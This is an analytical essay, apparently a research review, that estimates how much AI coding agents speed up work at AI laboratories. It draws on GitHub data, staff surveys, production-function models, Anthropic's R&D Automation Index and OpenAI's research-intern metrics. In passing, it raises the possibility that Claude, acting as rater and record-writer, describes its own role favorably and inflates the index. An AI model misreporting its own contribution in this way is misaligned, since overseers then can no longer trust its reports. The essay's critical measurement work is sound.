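After a pull request is merged, more work remains before anyone uses the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at six stages for more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

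| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

A developer with 17 times as many lines of code publishes only 30% more releases. Autocomplete accounts for 10 percentage points of that increase and supervised agents for 20. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software themselves. The 30% figure therefore excludes any indirect effect of those agents on releases.

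Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human attention. If the amount of code is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

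(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage initially depends on code. The first 1% increase in code raises that stage's output by θ percent. If θ is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 15%, and unlimited code raises it by 19%. These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because the formula holds human effort at each stage fixed, while developers can spend the time they save on writing code on reviewing it.

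The figures in the table are averages of individual percentage changes, so developers who did little before count as much as busy ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although total commits rise by only 11%. A release counts as one however many new features it has, so the 30% increase in releases may understate how much more software people received. The researchers studied people who adopted AI tools by the end of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about later models.

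App stores provide a separate check. Since mid-2025, developers have published more new apps, with sharp increases on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data can't show which explanation is right. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, which is most of what an AI laboratory's engineers write.

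### Days that hold more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI has looked for a speed-up inside a leading laboratory. OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository, so outsiders can read every change. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer who knew the codebase but had no AI tools. It then used the middle estimate to total the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

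In the second quarter of 2025, 2.0% of these working days included work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more unaided. A year later, 8.2% did. This comparison understates the jump, because the 2.0% represents only two days out of 101 and the share fell to about 1% for the rest of 2025. The share rose to 5.1% in the first quarter of 2026, after the release of much better coding models late in 2025.

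Epoch AI warns that estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI give only an upper bound on the time saved, even for days when they exceed 24 hours. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so the estimates describe the speed-up on new tasks. They also count 30 hours' worth of optional tooling the same as 30 hours' worth of essential work.

The estimated hours are also uncertain. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI spreads the hours for each pull request evenly over the days on which its commits were dated, so an engineer who commits several days' work at once can appear to have done it all in one day. The increase across quarters is better evidence than the level in any one quarter, because the same models made the estimates for every quarter using the same instructions. Even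 so, more than 90% of days in the latest quarter had less than 24 hours of estimated work, and the share of exceptional days doesn't measure how much faster the team was on average.

### What people report about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower". It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact definition in the question, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. The company still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

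A fourfold uplift means that a 40-hour week's work takes 10 hours. If coding took up only 40% of the week, AI could not produce that gain through coding alone. The answers can be right only if these researchers spent much more of their time coding, or if AI also speeds up most of the rest of their job, such as running experiments and tracking down faults. The second is possible at a company where Claude does much of that work too. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the tasks they do now, which would inflate their estimates. The poll's wording about projects they would have done anyway should reduce this problem if respondents followed it.

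METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported a 3x speed-up, while three questions about value produced medians between 1.4x and 2x.

METR gives an example in which work speeds up much more than its value increases. An academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without it, and works as before for the rest. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. By that measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast, but AI has added only a website to the research.

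Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know its research on such mistakes, reported smaller gains than any other group. The sample is also not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

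### Evidence that the gains are real

The strongest reason to still take a high code share seriously is that AI's work needs less and less correction. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task fell steadily over the year to mid-2026, including on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. The exact level is somewhat uncertain because a Claude model judges success and the mix of tasks changes over time. But the judge would have to be very biased to produce an increase that large without any real improvement.

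The same share of AI-written code speeds up work more when the code needs fewer corrections. If the engineer with 16 hours of coding a week spends a twentieth of her old week on review instead of a tenth, her speed-up rises from 1.35x to 1.45x. AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But people still have to check a great deal, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck.

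Skeptics can also go too far in dismissing work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had evidently not thought the problem worth that much of an engineer's time, so counting the fixes as four years saved would exaggerate the benefit. But measuring only uplift on old tasks would leave out the benefit entirely, even though customers now encounter far fewer of those errors.

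## From lines of code to research output: a worked model

AI's share of a company's code can rise without any increase in output, so the amount of code each engineer merges is a better starting point for estimating how much faster research goes. At Anthropic, that amount was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, the year Claude Code came out. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5 times for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times for the first quarter of 2026.

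Anthropic compares output with 2024 in the body of its essay but with 2021–2025 in the introduction, and the longer period includes a year when output was already rising. The difference is small. If output was flat through 2024 and averaged 1.5 times that level in 2025, the five-year average would be 1.1 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 8.8 times the 2024 level. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the baseline as the time before coding agents, which fits 2024 better.

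The company calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines regardless of quality. The AI-written share points to another problem. If Claude wrote 80% of merged lines, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 (8 × 0.2). But the company's engineers now mostly direct and review, and one employee had written no code for about five months, so much of that 20% is probably unattributed Claude code or generated files. If the 8x figure also includes generated files, they inflate it without reflecting anyone's work.

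### The simplest version

In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would imply about researcher uplift. He used a production function, a formula that turns the amounts of several inputs into the value of what they produce. A farm's production function might take land and labor and return tons of wheat. Kwa's takes code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results:

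Research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that a researcher spent coding before AI. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, researcher uplift is:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. A researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week still does, but she now produces 8 times as much code in those hours. Her output in the other 20 hours is unchanged.

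If research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions, she could gain at most 2x. The uplift is higher here, at 2.83x, because Cobb-Douglas allows extra code to make up for some of the other work. For example, she can have Claude test all ten settings instead of thinking hard about which is the most promising.

### Can code replace other work?

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ is 1.

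When σ is below 1, code and other work are complements. A researcher whose coding gets faster soon has more results than she can interpret, so she finishes coding early in the day and spends the rest of it reading and planning. When σ is above 1, code and other work are substitutes. She can then replace much of her planning with quick trials, so she spends most of the day directing coding agents.

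Kwa's general formula, which economists call a CES function (constant elasticity of substitution), covers both cases. If g is the coding uplift, and researchers divide their time in the most productive way both before and after AI, then:

U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For any assumed σ, the two equations together give both g and U. (At σ = 1, where the first formula would divide by zero, U is again M^β.) With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the results are:

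| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The researcher divides her week very differently in the top and bottom rows. At σ = 0.5, she codes for about 7 hours and spends 33 on other work, 1.7 times as much as before. At σ = 2, she codes for 33 hours, and her other work falls to about a third of what it was. In both rows she produces 8 times as much code, and her uplift is almost the same.

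METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that the estimate of uplift barely depends on σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is below 1, researchers move time away from coding, so coding must have sped up by more than 8x to produce 8x as much code, which raises the estimate. But code is also a poor replacement for other work, so each extra line adds less value, which lowers the estimate. Both effects reverse if σ is above 1.

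How well they cancel depends on M. Near σ = 1, raising σ by one unit changes the natural logarithm of U by about:

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 it is only 0.08, so with β = 0.5, changing σ by a whole unit changes the uplift by about 2%. A report that coding had become 8 times as *fast* would have been much less informative than the report of 8 times as much code, because with g = 8 the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2x at σ = 0.5 to 4.5x at σ = 2.

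An eightfold rise in code is also hard to explain if coding and researchers' other work are very strong complements. If the two had to stay in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because the researcher would have to spend all the time she saved on her other work. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast and take up just 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. A skeptic could argue instead that code is of little use without more human judgment, so people who write 8 times as much of it are wasting a lot of effort, and we can't tell from the line count whether Kwa or the skeptic is right.

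Uplift depends much more on β. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, 8 times as much code gives an uplift of 1.87x. If they used to spend 70%, it gives 4.29x. The uplift exceeds 2x only if β is above one third. Kwa's 50% is roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable. Nobody has published a measurement of β for Anthropic.

### A newer figure of 45x

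Anthropic reported in its prospectus that the average amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That would be more than a fivefold rise from the previous quarter, when the rise was 38%.

Some of the jump may be real, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training new internal models from July onward. But the company may also have changed what it counts. The essay's figure was for merged lines, while the prospectus refers to code "contributed" to the codebase. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and includes a warning from Anthropic that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

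Even if the count is sound, it can't support an estimate as firm as the one for the second quarter. Kwa's formulas, with β at 0.5, give these uplifts for the four quarters:

| Quarter | Code output relative to 2024 | Uplift at σ = 0.5 | Uplift at σ = 1 | Uplift at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| First of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.5x | 2.4x | 2.3x |
| Second of 2026 | 8x | 2.7x | 2.8x | 2.9x |
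| Third of 2026 | 45x | 3.7x | 6.7x | 12.2x |

In the spring, Anthropic's output happened to be close to the one value at which σ hardly affects the estimate. At 45x, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, so using the figure requires knowing how well code can replace other research work.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

So far the model treats all code alike. AI probably speeds up a throwaway plotting script more than the code for a large training run, and the script is worth less per line. Kwa therefore splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. He assumes the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so a 27x speed-up on low-stakes code would mean 3x on high-stakes code. He also assumes neither kind of code can easily replace the other.

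Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For total output to rise eightfold, AI must speed up low-stakes code 22.6x and high-stakes code 2.8x. Researchers then spend about three quarters of their coding time on high-stakes code, because it has become scarcer. They produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code as before. The average increase is 8x, but the value of their code rises only about 6.2x. The uplift is the square root of that, or 2.49x.

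The uplift is 2.33x if low-stakes work used to take up 90% of coding time, and 2.66x if it took up 30%. Kwa considers shares outside that range implausible. A share below 30%, for instance, would require AI to speed up low-stakes code more than 45-fold. Changing how easily one kind of code can replace the other moves these estimates by up to 11% and 17% respectively, so both stay above 2x.

But the cube root is a guess, and uplift would be lower if AI barely sped up high-stakes code. Kwa doubts that the speedup is so small, because programmers now write so little code by hand.

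### How much of the 8x is worth having

Every version above assumes that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line in 2024, but AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first randomized trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing the 8x increase in code by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4x, and the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

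Those developers used models from early 2025, and newer ones may be more or less wordy. Kwa argues, however, that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output had reached 2.5x, and his impression is that later models are not much wordier. If so, wordiness explains little of the rise from 2.5x to 8x. Even if the entire rise to 2.5x was padding, output has grown 3.2-fold since, which gives an uplift of 1.8x in the simplest version of the model. But Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

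Researchers may also produce working code that hardly advances their research. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching long agent runs, a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. AI makes most people there less than 25 times as fast at such work. If someone chooses to spend an hour this way instead of writing core code by hand, the result must be worth at least an hour of core code. That hour replaces fewer than 25 hours of work by hand, so each hour replaced is worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of core code. This floor is too low to give much support to the line count as a measure. The model already allows for some low-value code, because the value of extra code falls as its amount grows, but it would not account for code that people write for no good reason.

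One such reason is enjoyment. Kwa finds it plausible that coding has become more fun and that people now spend too much time on it. This would undermine the model's main idea, that researchers' use of their time shows what is valuable. If the researcher with the 40-hour week codes for 30 hours because she likes it, and produces 8 times as much code, her coding is only 5.3 times as fast and her other work has fallen by half. Her uplift is √(8 × 0.5), or 2x. It would be 2.3x if she went back to 20 hours of coding, even though she would merge fewer lines.

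The 8x is also an average over everyone who contributed code during the past twelve months, and an uneven rise produces less uplift than an even one. If nine engineers each double their code and a tenth merges 62 times as much as before, the average is 8x. The nine each have an uplift of 1.4x and the tenth has 7.9x, so the average uplift is 2.1x, compared with 2.8x if everyone's code had risen 8x. Some of these contributors don't do research, and Kwa notes that research would speed up less if most of the gain went to other jobs.

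The note gives only Kwa's opinion. Claude checked its mathematics but no second person did, although the tables do follow from the formulas. Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, accepts that a 2x uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remains might have very little value, which would leave about 2.7 times as much real code.

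The table shows what the simplest formula gives for different views of β and of how much code output really grew.

| Former share of time spent coding | 8x (all lines count) | 4.4x (after wordiness) | 2.7x (Rush's suggestion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x | 2.0x |

All these figures assume that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. If it makes other work just 1.3 times as fast, 2.83x becomes 3.22x. The staff poll's median of 4x, though probably too high, is also weak evidence of wider help. Kwa settles on about 2.5x from coding agents alone and considers less than 2x unlikely. His estimate of 2.5x is reasonable for the spring of 2026, but he is too confident that the uplift isn't below 2x. Modest amounts of wordiness, low-value code and uneven use would together push it that low, and he has no data from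 Anthropic on any of them.

### From researcher uplift to R&D acceleration

R&D acceleration also depends on computing power, so Kwa converts researcher uplift with a formula from Greenblatt, which appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

Research progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of R&D. If computing power stays the same, a researcher uplift of 2.83x speeds up the pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x, and doubling it takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5x. A researcher uplift above 2x is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress.

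Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and thinks 0.3 or 0.7 for labor is also somewhat plausible. With those values, a 2.83x uplift multiplies the pace by 1.37 to 2.07, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2.7x to 10x.

Greenblatt also accounts for growth in computing power, which Kwa leaves out. The formula covers research progress, meaning better algorithms, but models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. An uplift of 2.83x then makes overall progress 1.51 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3), and doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3x. Anthropic's safety threshold refers to overall progress in capabilities, so 5.3x is a better figure to compare with it than Kwa's 3.5x.

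Anthropic's estimate was much higher. It wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. That would be about 40x if Anthropic meant the 4x from the staff poll. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs, 40x corresponds to a labor exponent of about 0.25, below the lowest value he considers plausible. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the claim and wants the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

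In practice, computing power also grows. Kwa puts the growth at threefold a year, which by the formula multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 each year without any help from AI. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI alone would have only just doubled the pace. The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, five times the effort brings less than five times the progress.

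Coding agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, passed its monthly personnel expenses (excluding stock-based pay) in April 2026. If agents took a fifth of the computing power used for experiments, the 1.77x would fall to 1.60x.

Greenblatt's own estimate, made with low confidence, was that Mythos Preview gave researchers an uplift of only about 1.55x. His formulas convert that to an overall speed-up of about 1.2x, within the 1.15x to 1.3x that he had expected for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR later put Anthropic's pace at about 2x and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, so Greenblatt's expectation looks too low for the year. METR's estimate is weaker support for Kwa's model than it may seem,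 because the 45x figure leads to an overall speed-up of between 1.7x and 3x, depending on σ, and many other results would also have fit that range.

### What internal data would settle

Anthropic could replace most of these guesses with measurements. Records of how researchers spent their time before 2025 would give β, the input that matters most, and records from now would narrow down σ. With 8 times as much code, researchers spending 17% of their time on coding would suggest σ = 0.5, and 83% would suggest σ = 2. Calendars and activity logs might be good enough, though someone would have to decide whether waiting for an agent counts as coding.

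The company could easily test for wordiness by taking samples of code that people wrote in 2024 and code that Claude wrote in 2026, having a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much each sample shrinks. Research and product code are best tested separately, since engineers may tidy up code that customers depend on and leave experimental code as it is.

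The value of the code is harder to measure. Anthropic could check how much of it is still in use after three months, or how much went into experiments that changed a decision. It could also break down the 8x increase by team and by person, to show how much of it took place in research and whether a few heavy users account for most of it.

Transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code are another source, because a model can estimate from them how long each task would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses this method and treats the resulting time savings as only a soft upper bound on uplift. A laboratory could tighten the bound by asking staff, before each task, whether they would do it without AI.

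## Direct measures of AI's part in AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal data on how much of their research work AI does. These data are more direct evidence about research automation than revenue or the AI-written share of code, because they cover running experiments, analyzing results and planning as well as writing code. But the companies chose the measures and collected the data themselves, and none of the headline figures measures how much faster research has become.

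### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic announced on September 17 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the prototype that produced this figure, called the R&D Automation Index. The index rates work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. The table covers the top three levels.

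| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, so subtracting the 26% above AL3 leaves more than 64% at AL3. The 90% and 64% figures are easy to confuse because Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, makes clear that this share includes the work Claude leads.

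"Leads" means less than it seems to. A researcher has probably given Claude AL4 work if she asks it to rerun an experiment with three different settings and plot the results, and then checks the plot, even though she was the one who decided that the experiment was worth running.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records of work. These cover much more than code, but they capture some kinds of work more fully than others. An agent logs everything it does, while a researcher who spends an hour deciding to abandon an idea may write one line about it or nothing. If the records underrepresent such work, the index overstates AI's share.

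The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people direct 74 tasks that would each take four hours. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, but only about 8% of the work when it is measured in hours.

Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rater biased toward Claude could inflate the 26%, but a constant bias can't explain the rise from less than 1% in February. If the rater had wrongly rated 5% of ordinary work as AL4, the February figure would have been about 5%, provided that Anthropic used the same rater for both months.

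An error that grew over time is harder to rule out. By August, more of the work was probably near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, where rating mistakes are easiest to make. Claude may also have written more of the records by then and described its own role favorably in them. People could check by rating 400 randomly chosen tasks themselves, which would give the share to within about four percentage points.

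Even a perfect index would leave the speed-up uncertain, because it wouldn't show how much time AI saves on the 64% of work at AL3. Suppose the shares reflect how long the work would take without AI, the remaining 10% takes as long as before, and supervising AL4 work takes a tenth as long as doing it. If collaboration at AL3 halves the time people spend, they work 2.2 times as fast overall. If it saves them only a fifth of the time, they work 1.6 times as fast. If Claude had only collaborated on the 26% that it leads, the 2.2x would be 1.8x. The 64% at AL3 therefore matters more to the speed-up than the headline number does.

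### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks that people assign and direct, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

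Chief executive Sam Altman had set both deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so OpenAI was using its own measurements to judge whether it had kept its promise. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so although an agent that completes 90% of three-day tasks can carry out such tasks, in a sense an agent that completes 30% can too.

Much of the evidence is about how heavily researchers use agents. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they ran for less time than people worked.

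Agent runtime is a poor measure of work done. Someone who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours a day reaches 3.1 agent-workdays whether or not the results are good. If a new model finished the same jobs in half the time, the figure would drop to 1.55 even though the agents had improved. eWeek reasonably reads the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace.

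OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August 2026 than at any earlier time since tracking began in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output, but the company's computing power grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without help from AI.

A decline in requests for help is harder to explain away. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support and, to the company's knowledge, did not take them to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody had set a target for asking fewer questions, so the decline is decent evidence that agents solve a common problem. But it covers only troubleshooting, which is one bottleneck among many.

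OpenAI sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities: deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output. That measure probably understates planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, and deciding to cancel an experiment takes far fewer tokens than writing the code to run it. Still, OpenAI says that people set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

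The most relevant measurements are agents' success rates. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had completed it. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks.

That range is well short of the "few days" in the definition of an intern, though an actual intern also needs help. One intervention could be a five-minute correction or a complete change of plan, so agents may save researchers most of a day on these tasks even though someone has to monitor them. But the figure counts against the idea that OpenAI's agents can do long research tasks on their own.

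Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat from January to July, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own description of them. If he is right, the chart of those results is weak evidence of an acceleration. Agents could still have been improving, though, because researchers were giving them harder work. For example, agents might complete 60% of 4–8 hour tasks in January and 80% of similar tasks in July. If half of their July tasks are harder ones of the same length, and they complete 40% of those, their overall success rate is still 60%.

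Success rates can also mislead in the opposite direction, rising because researchers learn which tasks to do themselves. OpenAI could remove both problems by rerunning a fixed set of January's tasks with each new model.

### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. This is a harder test than either company's September figures. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress.

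The trend in Anthropic's version of the ECI could have supported either answer, depending on the date chosen for the break in the trend. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the company's estimates for two dates. With the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the score's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the release of Opus 4.6, about two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

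The second ratio was calculated over a very short period. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, according to the post's estimate from Anthropic's graph. If the score had then risen at the old pace for another six months, the average over the eight months would have been 24 points a year, only 1.5 times the old pace. That is a good reason to require a *sustained* doubling. The cause matters too, because a much larger training run can produce an 8-point jump without any AI doing research.

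METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR thought the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A test based on the rate of progress accounts for that possibility because it doesn't depend on how much work people still do.

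The answer may have changed by October. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is close to the threshold. But METR compared the pace with a year earlier, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, and a company usually publishes a system card only when it releases a model, so people who relied on system cards alone would have learned of the change late.

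### Most of the code, but less than double the progress

In the spring of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, yet the company judged that the pace of progress had not doubled. Both can be true even if the code is as good as what people would have written. If AI helps only with code, and extra code can't replace her other work, a researcher who used to spend half her week coding becomes at most twice as productive. Under Redwood Research's formulas, even doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only 1.3 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

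According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving while people still control the direction. On that path, the share of code written by AI could reach 100% well before progress doubles.

The index is consistent with this too. In the examples above, it implied that staff work 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast, while Redwood's formulas require a researcher uplift of about 5.3x for AI alone to double overall progress. Either AI's help grew a lot between August and METR's assessment in October, or those formulas are too pessimistic, or AI saves more time at AL3 than the examples assume. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

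### Giving agents a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can take a research question and produce a good paper, which neither company's figures cover. They gave agents the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An author of each original paper graded the agent's version.

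One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and access to chips for experiments and the open web.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to patch a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted the outcome thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, so the engineering was better than most of them expected.

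The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

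The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions their own way, and had coauthored the study. Any of these could have made them harsher, but their scores were so low that a modest bias would probably not have changed the verdict. Blind review also has problems. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicize only the one that a conference accepts.

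Two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, so a flaw specific to Claude or its software is a less likely cause. Newer models may do better. The experiment also provides little evidence about research that consists of improving a number, such as the cost of a training run, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much AI progress comes from such work.

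These results fit the index better than they first appear to, because the index rates tasks, and Claude can lead most of the tasks in a project without being able to lead the whole project. The agents ran experiments capably but chose the wrong ones.

There is some evidence that AI models' research judgment is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

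### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

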